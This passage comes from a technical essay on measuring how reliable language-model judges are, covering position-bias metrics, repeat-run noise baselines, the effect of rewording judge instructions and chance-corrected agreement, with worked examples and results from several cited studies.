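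PF improves on the second measure when flips are rare. The judge with 3 flips in 1,000 has a PF of −0.003, which is a much more accurate description than an ipr of 1. But the improvement comes from dividing by all the items, which the first measure already did.

PF is still useful for estimating how much position changes a win rate. In the example, answer X wins 62.5% of comparisons when it comes first and 52.5% when it comes second, and PF is this 10-point drop. A developer who tested only with X first would overstate its win rate by 5 points compared with the average over both orders. The sign of PF shows which slot the judge favors. Claude-3.5-Sonnet has a PF of 0.22 on DevBench, so an answer's chance of winning is on average 22 points higher in the second slot than in the first.

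### What PC and PF give together

Every item is stable, a primacy flip or a recency flip, so the two flip rates add up to $1 - PC$. Their difference is PF. A reader who has both numbers can therefore recover the two rates:

$$\frac{p}{n} = \frac{1 - PC - PF}{2}, \qquad \frac{r}{n} = \frac{1 - PC + PF}{2}.$$

Neither rate can be negative, which sets a limit on the size of PF:

$$|PF| \le 1 - PC.$$

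The table below applies these formulas to the example and to five judges that Shi and colleagues tested on DevBench. The published figures are rounded to two decimal places, so the recovered rates could be off by about half a percentage point.

| Judge | PC | PF | Largest possible size of PF | Primacy flips | Recency flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with 200 questions | 0.75 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
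| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 1% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.24 | 13% | 11% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | −0.45 | 0.46 | 45.5% | 0.5% |

Claude-3.5-Sonnet and GPT-3.5-Turbo have the same PC, but nearly all of Claude's flips favour the second answer, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's go in both directions. Llama-4-Scout is exactly at the limit, so all its flips went to the second answer. Shi and colleagues report pairwise results for 22 judges on two benchmarks, and none of the 44 pairs of figures violates the limit.

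Because of this limit, a judge with a PC of 0.9 cannot have a PF beyond 0.1 in either direction, even if all its flips favour the same position. Points on a plot of PF against PC must therefore form an arrow that narrows towards the right. They observe this shape and conclude that judges generally become fairer as they become more consistent, but the limit would produce it even if consistent judges did not flip more evenly. Dividing PF by $1 - PC$ tests whether they do. The result is $(r-p)/(r+p)$, which equals irr minus ipr, so the second of the older measures is useful here. It is 0.92 for Claude-3.5-Sonnet and 0.97 for Claude-3-Haiku, so their flips are almost equally one-sided, although Claude-3-Haiku has three times as many.

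For the same reason, Labruna and colleagues are wrong to call PF and PC "orthogonal phenomena". Two judges with the same PC can differ in PF, but PF can vary only a little when PC is high.

Labruna and colleagues also report only the absolute value of PF, which hides the direction. Their accuracy figures restore it. Suppose a model is right on a share $a_1$ of items when the better answer comes first and on a share $a_2$ when it comes second. Items that it gets right only in the first case are primacy flips, and items that it gets right only in the second case are recency flips. The items that it gets right both times appear in both shares and drop out of the difference, so

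$$PF = a_2 - a_1.$$

In each of the 807 pairs of Reddit replies in *Winning Arguments*, one reply changed the original poster's mind. Gemma-3-12B picked that reply 30.2% of the time when it came first and 82.3% when it came second, so its PF is about 0.52. By the limit above, its PC is at most 0.48.

### The share of wins for the first slot

A simpler way to measure direction is to count how often the first slot wins over both orders. *Reliability without Validity* defines position bias as $|P(A) - 0.5|$, where $P(A)$ is the share of all verdicts that go to the answer labelled A. When the judge has only two options, each stable item gives one win to A and one to B, each primacy flip gives two wins to A, and each recency flip gives none. So

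$$P(A) = \frac{(n - p - r) + 2p}{2n} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{PF}{2},$$

and position bias is half the size of PF. In the example, A wins 220 of the 400 verdicts. $P(A)$ is 0.55 and position bias is 0.05, against a PF of −0.10.

*Reliability without Validity* reports position bias on MT-Bench for 21 judges, ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. It recommends checking that a judge's bias is below 0.10. In a two-option test, that threshold would correspond to a PF of 0.20 in either direction, and any judge with a PC above 0.8 would pass automatically.

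However, doubling the published figures does not give PF, because the judges could declare a tie. The paper reports a flip rate of 0.189 for Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench. If the judge had only two options, its position bias could be at most half of that, or 0.095, but the reported figure is twice as large. The same conflict appears for 9 of the 17 judges with both numbers reported on MT-Bench. The two sets of figures come from separate runs, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

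They could result from how $P(A)$ counts ties, which the paper does not specify. If a tie counts as a non-win for A, a judge with no lean that declares ties 38% of the time has a $P(A)$ of 0.31 and a position bias of 0.19. If the calculation drops ties, each flip has a larger effect because the denominator is smaller.

The previous section's example with ties, which had 20 full reversals and 40 half-changes among 200 pairs, shows how much the rules differ. Suppose that 15 of the reversals and 30 of the half-changes favour the first answer, A, and the rest favour the second, B. Of the 400 verdicts, 180 then go to A, 140 go to B and 80 are ties.

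| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| PF, with a half-change counted as a flip | (15 − 45) / 200 | −0.15 |
| Mean verdict, with A = 1, B = −1 and a tie = 0 | (180 − 140) / 400 | +0.10 |
| $P(A)$, with a tie counted as half a win | (180 + 40) / 400 | 0.55 |
| $P(A)$, without ties | 180 / 320 | 0.563 |
| $P(A)$, with a tie counted as no win | 180 / 400 | 0.45 |

The last rule puts $P(A)$ below one half for a judge that favours the first answer. The published measure also drops the sign, so a reader could not detect the mistake. A measured position bias close to zero would not be reassuring under that rule either, because a preference for the first answer could offset the wins that A loses to ties.

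*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean verdict, the second row of the table, and calls it the position score. In a two-option test, it equals PF with the sign reversed. When ties are allowed, it gives a half-change half the weight of a reversal, whereas Shi and colleagues' PF gives both the same weight. The benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, and twelve judges compared each pair on five criteria, including relevance and truthfulness. The average position score was +0.14, a lean towards the first answer. Judges chose the first slot in both orders 15.0% of the time and the second slot in both orders 4.2%.

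GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B kept similar shares of their verdicts after the swap, 67.0% and 68.1%, but GPT-4o-mini favoured the first slot, with a position score of +0.16. It chose the first slot in both orders in 22.1% of cases and the second slot in 6.7%. Qwen3-32B had a position score of −0.01, and the corresponding shares were 4.9% and 5.7%. Those two shares account for only a third of the verdicts that Qwen3-32B changed, and the other two thirds moved between a tie and a preference. GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the second slot, with a score of −0.07.

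Gondara and colleagues arrive at nearly the same quantity by treating each verdict as the sum of two parts. Their judges answer on a five-step scale, from +2 for a strong win by Response A to −2 for a strong win by Response B. If $q$ is the judge's preference for a particular candidate and $b$ is its preference for slot A, the two orders give

$$v_1 = q + b, \qquad v_2 = -q + b,$$

because the candidate changes slots and the slot preference stays put. Averaging the two verdicts leaves $b$. If every verdict were +1 or −1, the mean of $b$ over all items would equal −PF. On the five-step scale it also reflects how strongly the judge leans, so it does not convert into a rate of flips.

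Over 500 candidates per judge, the mean of $b$ was −0.33 for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, and +0.89 for Nemotron. Gondara and colleagues checked this by having each judge compare answers with identical copies, where any verdict other than a tie must come from position. The tie rate on these 4,000 comparisons was 95.8% for DeepSeek, 99.6% for Qwen and 42.3% for Nemotron. Nemotron's mean verdict was +0.92, so the check gives almost the same bias without assuming that the two parts add up. DeepSeek and Qwen rarely favoured either position when the answers were identical, so their lean seems to appear only when the answers differ.

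### Biases that cancel

A signed score can be close to zero because the judge has no lean or because opposite leans have cancelled out. GPT-4 has a PF of 0.02 on MT-Bench and −0.13 on DevBench, with almost the same PC on both. Shi and colleagues describe it as favouring recency on MT-Bench and primacy on DevBench, although 0.02 is a very small lean. The average of the two scores is −0.055, less than half the size of the bias on DevBench. The recovered rates imply that about 15% of GPT-4's verdicts on DevBench were primacy flips and 2% were recency flips.

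In results from Labruna and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B favoured the first answer on one dataset and the second on another. On WebGPT, a set of paired answers to open-ended questions with human ratings, it was right 83.7% of the time when the better answer came first and 37.2% when it came second, which gives a PF of about −0.47. On *Winning Arguments*, its PF was about +0.35. The average of the two is −0.06, which would make the judge look nearly fair. All five models tested favoured the second reply on *Winning Arguments*, and four of the five favoured the first answer on WebGPT. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from online discussions that the stronger argument tends to come later, as a rebuttal, but they did not test this.

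Averages within a benchmark can also hide variation in position bias. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has a mean PF of 0.01, but Shi and colleagues report a spread of 0.17 around it. Some of that spread must be sampling noise, since each task contains few questions. Mikhailov and colleagues compared larger groups, and the preference for the first slot still ranged from +0.06 for naturalness to +0.20 for relevance. By language, it was +0.20 to +0.21 in English, Norwegian and Spanish but only +0.07 to +0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. The questions and the models that wrote the answers also differ between languages, so language may not be the cause.

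Leans toward one position can even cancel out across questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that the first answer won the majority of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on 17 of 29 questions, which is close to an even split (p = 0.458). But on 24 of the 29 questions, the verdicts deviated significantly from an even split between positions. For GPT-4o-mini, the first answer won on 21 of the 29 (p = 0.024). A lean on one question is evidence of position bias only if the judge also saw the answers in the opposite order, because otherwise the first answer may just be better.

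PC does not have this problem, since a flip in either direction lowers it. A PF near zero with a low PC is therefore a reason to look at the tasks separately. For a single task, McNemar's test can show whether a split such as 35 to 15 is more uneven than chance would produce.

### Lists of three or more

With three answers, a judge can favour the first, the middle or the last, and one signed number cannot describe all three. Shi and colleagues extend PF to lists by counting a choice of the first answer towards primacy and a choice of any later answer towards recency.

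This shifts the neutral point away from zero. A judge that picks one of three positions at random picks the first one third of the time and a later one two thirds of the time. It is inconsistent on 8 lists out of 9. If each choice on an inconsistent list counts as one vote for primacy or recency, its PF is

$$\frac{8}{9} \times \left(\frac{2}{3} - \frac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.30,$$

which looks like a clear recency bias in a judge that has none. Classifying each inconsistent list by the majority of its three choices would give 0.37.

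Under the first way of counting, a judge with no lean has an expected PF of $(1 - PC)/3$. The table compares this baseline with the results for lists of three on MT-Bench.

| Judge | PC | PF | PF expected with no lean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 | +0.18 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.22 | −0.27 |

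GPT-3.5-Turbo's PF is the closest to zero but the furthest from the baseline, which is the PF the formula gives a neutral judge. To get a PF of −0.05, it would have to pick the first answer in about 54% of its choices in inconsistent lists, compared with 33% for a neutral judge. The formula would also give a neutral judge most of the PF that makes Claude-3.5-Sonnet and GPT-4o look moderately biased towards later answers.

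The problem grows with the length of the list. Over all choices, a random judge scores $1 - 2/k$ on $k$ answers, or 0.6 on five. Subtracting this baseline would set a random judge's score to zero, but reporting the share of wins at each position is simpler and keeps more information. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports these shares for 15,000 rankings of five answers. An answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 0.179 to 0.224 depending on its position, compared with 0.2 for no bias.

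The same paper reports a correlation of 0.047 between an answer's position and its final rank. A correlation can detect a steady preference for earlier or later answers but can miss other patterns. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long input. A judge with this bias could favour the first and last answers equally over the middle ones, and the correlation would be close to zero.

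## Separating the effect of a change from the judge's own noise

Some verdicts that change after a swap or a paraphrase would also have changed if the tester had sent the original prompt again. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Commercial services can return different outputs for identical prompts even at a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, suggests that one cause is rounding error, which can vary with the other requests a server is processing.

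The repeat baseline is how often the judge agrees with itself when the tester sends the identical prompt again. In the example with 200 questions, suppose a rerun changes the winner on 24 questions in the original order and on 16 in the swapped order. The judge's average self-disagreement is then 20/200 = 0.10, and its repeat baseline is 0.90. The swap changed 50 winners, a flip rate of 0.25, which exceeds the judge's own noise by 0.15.

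### Repetition stability and its floor

Shi and colleagues measure noise with repetition stability (RS). They send each prompt several times, find the share of trials that return the most frequent verdict, and average this share over the items:

$$RS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\max_k n_{jk}}{t},$$

where $n_{jk}$ is the number of the $t$ trials on item $j$ that return verdict $k$. This is the majority share applied to identical prompts, and it cannot fall anywhere near zero. With three trials and two options, a judge that flips a coin returns the same verdict every time on a quarter of the items, which score 1. It splits two to one on the others, which score 2/3. Its expected RS is therefore

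$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.75.$$

The floor falls slowly as the number of trials grows.

| Trials per item | Expected RS of a coin-flipping judge, two options |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.56 |

RS also makes moderate noise look small. When three trials split two to one, two of the three pairs of trials disagree, but that item's RS drops by only a third. So with three trials and two options, self-disagreement is exactly $2(1 - RS)$. An RS of 0.95 means that two runs of the same prompt disagree on 10% of items.

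*The Coin Flip Judge?* measures noise over 50 trials per question and reports a mean flip rate of 14%, with a maximum of 56%. This rate appears to be the share of trials that differ from the majority verdict, because the paper concludes from it that a benchmark of 100 questions with one trial each would contain about 14 wrong outcomes. (Taking the majority of 11 trials would reduce that to about 5.) Two randomly chosen trials can disagree nearly twice as often as one trial differs from the majority, so the 14% can't be compared directly with a flip rate between two runs.

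### What the subtraction measures

Bellibatlu and colleagues build the repeat baseline into their main measure. Each item goes to the judge four times, twice under each of two wordings of the instruction. They calculate the Judge Sensitivity Score across the two wordings, $JSS_{\text{para}}$, and the same agreement rate across identical prompts, $JSS_{\text{rep}}$. Their endpoint is the difference:

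$$\Delta JSS = JSS_{\text{para}} - JSS_{\text{rep}}.$$

A negative $\Delta JSS$ means that rewording the instruction reduces agreement more than repeating it does. The excess flip rate is $-\Delta JSS$.

To see what this number measures, take one item with two possible verdicts, X and Y. Suppose that the judge picks X with probability $p$ under the original version and $q$ under the changed version, and that separate runs are independent. The verdict differs between versions if the judge picks X and then Y, or Y and then X:

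$$\text{flip rate} = p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p + q - 2pq.$$

Two runs of the original version disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs of the changed version with probability $2q(1-q)$. The average of these is $p + q - p^2 - q^2$. Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves

$$\text{excess} = p^2 + q^2 - 2pq = (p - q)^2.$$

If $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.7$, the flip rate is 0.34. Self-disagreement is 0.18 under the original version and 0.42 under the changed version, for an average of 0.30. The excess is only 0.04, although the change made the judge 20 percentage points less likely to pick X. A shift of 5 percentage points would produce an excess of 0.0025, or one extra flip in 400 items.

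Over a whole test, the excess is the average of the squared shifts, so its square root gives the typical size of a shift (the root mean square). An excess of 0.04 could come from a 20-point shift on every item, or from a complete reversal on 4% of the items and no shift on the rest.

The same steps work for any number of verdicts. If the judge returns verdict $k$ on item $i$ with probability $p_{ik}$ under one version and $q_{ik}$ under the other, a test of $n$ items gives the general form that Bellibatlu and colleagues state:

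$$\Delta JSS = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}(p_{ik} - q_{ik})^2.$$

The right-hand side is the expected value, and a sample can fall above or below it. The expected value is below zero whenever the two prompts produce even slightly different probabilities on any item, so with enough data, almost any paraphrase would have a statistically significant effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also test whether the loss exceeds 0.02, the smallest loss they consider meaningful.

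The identity holds only if the tester repeats both versions. Subtracting only the judge's self-disagreement on the original version gives $(p-q)(2p-1)$, which is 0.16 in the example. Subtracting only its self-disagreement on the changed version gives −0.08, which would suggest that the change made the judge more consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues at one point describe the baseline as a repeat of a single wording, but their diagram shows repeats of both.

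The excess also includes changes in how decisive a judge is. If a judge picks X 60% of the time under one wording and always under another, the excess is 0.16, even though X is the usual winner under both. A tester who cares only about the usual winner could run each version many times and compare the majorities. *The Coin Flip Judge?* takes this approach with two judges from one provider and reports that equivalent wordings changed 25% of outcomes. Comparing majorities misses any shift that leaves the usual winner in place, such as a drop from 90% to 70% in how often the judge picks X.

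### The cost of rewording an instruction

The benchmark from Bellibatlu and colleagues, which replaces a withdrawn first version, has 880 items in four tasks:

- For factuality, the judge decides whether each of 250 statements is correct.
- For coherence, it rates 250 summaries from 1 to 5.
- For relevance, it picks the passage that better answers a query, on 250 items.
- For preference, it picks the better of two chatbot responses, on 130 items.

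Each item comes with two of the five instruction wordings for its task. The researchers tested 25 judges and ran all but one at temperature zero. The table gives the average $\Delta JSS$ first for judges with a repeat baseline of at least 0.90, then for every judge with a result.

| Task | Judges with a baseline of at least 0.90 | Mean ΔJSS for those judges | Mean ΔJSS for all judges |
|---|---|---|---|
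| Coherence | 19 | −0.181 | −0.158 |
| Factuality | 24 | −0.057 | −0.057 |
| Preference | 20 | −0.045 | −0.042 |
| Relevance | 24 | −0.034 | −0.039 |

Rewording the instruction changed about 18 more coherence ratings per 100 than repeating it did, partly because a five-point scale gives a judge more ways to change its answer. For factuality, the loss of 0.057 corresponds to a typical shift of 24 percentage points in the probability of a YES. But many of these judges hardly ever changed a verdict on a repeat, and for them the loss is better described as a complete reversal on a small share of the items. Only coherence and factuality clearly exceeded the 0.02 threshold once the researchers allowed for similarities between judges from the same vendor.

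The repeat baseline matters most where two judges have similar raw scores. On coherence, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same rating under both wordings 66.8% of the time, and one version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 62.8% of the time. Llama always repeated its rating when the prompt stayed the same, so all of its 0.332 loss came from the wording. DeepSeek repeated its rating only 63.0% of the time under the same prompt, so its measured loss from the change in wording was only 0.002. A developer could make the Llama judge reproducible by always using the same wording, but that would barely improve the DeepSeek judge's consistency.

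These losses depend on the assumption that the two wordings mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program to check that both wordings in each pair call for the same set of answers and that neither reverses the question. They did not have people or an independent model rate whether the 40 pairs of instructions are equivalent. Some of the loss could therefore be a correct response to a small difference in meaning.

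### When noise hides a real shift

Noise can hide the effect of wording, because a judge that often disagrees with itself has less agreement left to lose. A small excess therefore does not always mean that the wording has little influence. With a loss of 0.002, the DeepSeek judge might be insensitive to wording, or too noisy for the test to detect an effect.

How much noise hides depends on which items it affects. An earlier method for correcting noise, from Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, is a useful starting point. They suppose that the judge has an underlying decision on each item and that noise reverses it with probability $\varepsilon$, which they call flipping noise. If the judge's underlying accuracy in one answer order is $a$, the observed accuracy is $a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon$. Solving for $a$ gives

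$$a = \frac{a_{\text{observed}} - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

Wei and colleagues apply this correction separately to the accuracy in each order, and define position bias as the difference between the two corrected accuracies. They therefore correct the direction of the bias (preference fairness with the sign reversed), not the flip rate. If a judge's observed accuracy is 0.80 when the better answer comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 in both orders, the corrected accuracies are 0.833 and 0.611, and the bias rises from 0.20 to 0.222. The bias rises because random reversals pull both observed accuracies towards one half, which narrows the difference between them, and the correction undoes this. The same reversals inflate a flip rate because they add flips.

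The same model shows how much of a wording effect would survive noise that affects every item equally. Let $D = 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ be the judge's self-disagreement. If rewording reverses the underlying decision on a share $f$ of the items, the probability of a given verdict on those items moves from $1-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, or the other way, and the excess flip rate is

$$f(1-2\varepsilon)^2 = f(1 - 2D).$$

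With a repeat baseline of 0.90, $D$ is 0.10, and the measured excess would be 80% of the true effect. In the running example, the excess of 0.15 would imply that the swap reversed 0.15/0.80, or about 19%, of the underlying decisions.

But noise usually affects close comparisons most, and a new wording is also most likely to change the verdict on those items. Suppose that 20 of 100 items are borderline and that, without noise, changing the wording flips the verdict on all 20. The excess would be 0.20. If noise instead makes the verdict on those 20 items a coin flip under either wording, the excess falls to zero, even though the judge still agrees with itself on 90% of all the items.

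Bellibatlu and colleagues address this problem with a readability bar, reporting but not interpreting $\Delta JSS$ for judges with a repeat baseline below 0.90. They chose the bar after a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered the baseline to 0.864 and the whole effect disappeared. The bar excludes 11 of the 98 judge-task combinations with a result, six of them on coherence. But the example with 20 borderline items shows that a large effect can still go undetected in a judge that meets the bar.

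The bar also creates a selection problem. $\Delta JSS$ subtracts the repeat baseline, so a judge whose baseline is high by luck is more likely both to pass and to show a large loss. The bar can also remove whole model families. On coherence, it excludes all three DeepSeek judges and the only Zhipu judge. The six excluded judges had an average loss of 0.084, less than half that of the other 19, so removing them increases the study's largest result. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that the bar favours their headline finding and report that every pooled conclusion holds without it.

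### One judge inside an agent harness

Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that manages a model's calls during longer tasks. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty, and the researchers could not control the temperature. The model, items and wordings were the same as in the direct test.

| Task | Access | Agreement across wordings | Repeat baseline | ΔJSS |
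|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Direct | 0.956 | 1.000 | −0.044 |
| Factuality | Harness | 0.900 | 0.910 | −0.010 |
| Coherence | Direct | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| Coherence | Harness | 0.560 | 0.684 | −0.124 |
| Relevance | Direct | 0.930 | 0.990 | −0.058 |
| Relevance | Harness | 0.800 | 0.829 | −0.029 |
| Preference | Direct | 0.896 | 0.965 | −0.081 |
| Preference | Harness | 0.869 | 0.881 | −0.012 |

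(On relevance and preference, $\Delta JSS$ uses only one order of the answers, so it can differ slightly from the gap between the two columns before it.)

The judge was less consistent in the harness than in the direct test on every task, yet its measured sensitivity to wording fell by between 40% and about 85%. On factuality, verdicts differed between wordings on 10.0% of items in the harness, compared with 4.4% in the direct test. But repeats of the same prompt in the harness disagreed on 9.0% of items, so the excess disagreement from changing the wording shrank to one percentage point.

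Noise spread evenly over the items would have hidden less of the loss. With a baseline of 0.910, it would have reduced the loss on factuality from 0.044 to about 0.036, but the measured loss was 0.010. On preference, it would have reduced the loss from 0.081 to about 0.062, but the measured loss was 0.012. These samples are small, so part of the gap may be chance. The pattern still fits Bellibatlu and colleagues' suggestion that the harness made already borderline items less stable. The factuality result also passes the 0.90 bar, so a tester who had only the harness data would not have seen a problem by checking against that bar.

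How serious this is depends on what the tester wants to know. For a developer who will run the judge in that harness, the small excess correctly shows that a new wording adds little to the existing disagreement. It would mislead a developer who plans to remove the noise, for example by taking a majority vote over many runs, because the influence of the wording could then reappear.

### How much verdicts change on a rerun

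Ayyagari measured noise in four judges at temperature zero. Each judge evaluated answers from ten models on three benchmarks, ten times per item. The flip rate was the share of pairs of runs with different verdicts, averaged over the items. On the two benchmarks with pairwise verdicts, the flip rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts.

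Ayyagari also splits the flip rate into two parts: the share of items on which the judge ever changes its verdict, and the flip rate on those items alone. In a pilot with 50 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on 20% of the items, and two runs disagreed 32.2% of the time on those items. Multiplying the two gives the overall flip rate of 6.4%. The split shows whether noise is concentrated in some of the items, which matters for judging how much a repeat baseline might hide. The first part grows with the number of reruns, so it is comparable only between tests with the same number of reruns.

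Caching can make agreement in a repeat baseline misleadingly high. If a provider stores a verdict and returns it when the same prompt arrives again, the rerun contains no new judgment. A paraphrase would not match the stored prompt, so caching would remove noise from the baseline but not from the comparison between wordings, and the difference between their flip rates would overstate the effect of the paraphrase. Ayyagari took no steps to prevent caching and therefore treats the measured flip rates as lower bounds.

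In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) compared the effect of rerunning a judge with the effect of changing its instructions. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Yorke presented each pair in both orders and averaged the two verdicts to determine whether GPT-4.1 mini won, lost or tied. She tested all eight combinations of two sets of criteria, two output formats and two task descriptions. She ran the default combination three times and the others twice, all on the same day at temperature zero.

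The three default runs gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. On average, 21.2% of the outcomes changed between two runs, but the score moved by only about a point because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Close comparisons changed most often. A rerun changed 43.4% of the outcomes that another run had scored as an exact tie, but only about 5% of those with the two largest margins.

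This rate is much higher than the 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the studies differ in more than the judge. Yorke compared two models with nearly equal scores, and each outcome depended on two verdicts, either of which could change. The rule for ties had a smaller effect. Yorke counted a win if the judge declared a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other. Counting a tie instead would lower the rate from 21.2% to 19.3%.

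The table compares the default setup with four others. The excess is the share of changed outcomes minus the average rerun disagreement of the two setups being compared, following the squared-difference identity.

| Setup | Outcomes changed from default | Setup's own rerun disagreement | Excess | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a description of the task as coding help | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points | +0.47 |
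| Puts accuracy first | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points | −0.49 |
| Asks only for a verdict | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points | −4.09 |
| Puts accuracy first and asks only for a verdict | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 points | −3.96 |

Without the reruns, the accuracy-first criteria would appear to change more than a quarter of the outcomes, but about three quarters of that figure is noise. The verdict-only setup has a much larger effect, mainly because it raises the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. Only 4.0% of the outcomes reverse from one winner to the other. These prompt changes are broader than a paraphrase. The verdict-only setup drops the instruction to reason first and several others, so some of its effect may come from giving the judge a different task.

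Yorke's results also show why both setups need a rerun. Verdicts change much less between runs of the verdict-only setup than between runs of the default. Subtracting only the default's disagreement between runs would give an excess of 20.5 points, while subtracting only the verdict-only setup's would give 36.0. For the coding description, subtracting only the default's disagreement reduces the excess from 3.8 points to 2.1, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

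The tester has to measure the repeat baseline under the same conditions as the change, rather than take one from another study, because the items, output format and software all affect it. In the direct test by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its factuality verdicts on a repeat, but in the agent harness it changed 31.6% of its coherence ratings. In Ayyagari's work, its rate of change on a repeat was 0.13% on the full Arena-Hard benchmark and almost 2.9% in a pilot with 80 prompts and a different pair of models.

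### A consistency figure without a baseline

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* that their judge gave the same verdict under two prompts in 275 of 299 cases (92.0%). The judge, Qwen3.5-397B, read conversations between a simulated user and an assistant and decided whether the assistant had agreed with a claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused to engage. The second prompt asked for a different output format and told the judge to set out its evidence and reasoning before the verdict, so the 92.0% measures agreement across more than a change of wording.

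Nogueira and colleagues attribute the 24 changed verdicts to noise on ambiguous conversations, but they did not rerun the judge with an unchanged prompt. The expected flip rate between two prompts is at least as high as the judge's average self-disagreement under them, so the observed 8.0% is an estimated upper limit on that self-disagreement. The data are consistent both with self-disagreement of 8.0%, which would mean the new prompt had no measurable effect, and with none, which would mean the new prompt accounts for all 24 changes.

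The same paper reports 79.1% agreement between repeated runs, but this is not the missing baseline, because the simulated user and the assistant held each conversation again and the judge read two different transcripts. The 20.9% disagreement therefore combines changes in the conversation with changes in the judgment.

### Repeatable verdicts and position bias

A judge with a high repeat baseline can still be unfair, because it can favour the same position every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest of 17 judges, but changed 18.9% of its verdicts after a swap. As the previous section explained, its published position-bias score is hard to reconcile with that flip rate, but the flip rate alone shows that answer order affected its verdicts.

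The paper labels test-retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, but the published numbers fit plain agreement better. With three runs per item and few three-way splits, plain agreement should be about twice the majority share minus one. Claude Opus 4.6's majority share of 0.979 gives 0.958, which matches its published reliability exactly. The other judges with three runs match almost as closely. If the published reliability is plain agreement, one minus that number is self-disagreement, and subtracting self-disagreement from the flip rate gives a rough estimate of the excess.

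| Judge and benchmark | Swap flip rate | Self-disagreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, MT-Bench | 18.9% | 0.8% | 18.1 points |
| Minimax M2.7, MT-Bench | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, MT-Bench | 4.1% | 5.4% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen 3 8B, JudgeBench | 36.7% | 2.1% | 34.6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, JudgeBench | 38.0% | 10.4% | 27.6 points |

Qwen 3 8B and Minimax M2.7 have nearly the same flip rate on MT-Bench, but noise accounts for most of Minimax's flips and almost none of Qwen's. Rerunning Qwen and taking a majority vote would therefore leave its flip rate almost unchanged. On JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers, Qwen's flip rate almost doubles, to 36.7%, while its self-disagreement rises only to 2.1%.

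The negative difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a reason to treat these estimates with caution, because the expected excess cannot be negative if the flip rate and the baseline come from single runs and cover both orders equally. One possible explanation is that the researchers calculated flips from the majority verdict in each order, which would remove some of the noise before the comparison.

Similar rerun flip rates in both answer orders don't rule out position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would have a rate of zero in both. In Ayyagari's pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge had a rerun flip rate of 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same model won overall in both. The paper concludes that this rules out position bias for that pair of models. The unchanged winner shows only that any position bias was too small to outweigh the difference in quality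 between the two models, one of which was a lighter version of the other. Measuring the bias would require comparing the verdicts on each item across the two orders.

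## Chance-corrected agreement between original and changed verdicts

Suppose a factuality judge outputs YES at random 95% of the time, regardless of the statement. Under two wordings, it outputs YES twice with probability 0.95² and NO twice with probability 0.05², so its expected JSS is 0.905. On the factuality task in JudgeSense, 13 of the 25 judges that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested scored lower.

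Chance-corrected agreement is meant to give such a judge no credit. Let $P_o$ be the observed agreement, which is PC in a swap test and JSS in an instruction paraphrase test, and let $P_e$ be the agreement that a model of chance predicts. The coefficients in this section nearly all have the form

$$\frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = 1 - \frac{\text{flip rate}}{1 - P_e}.$$

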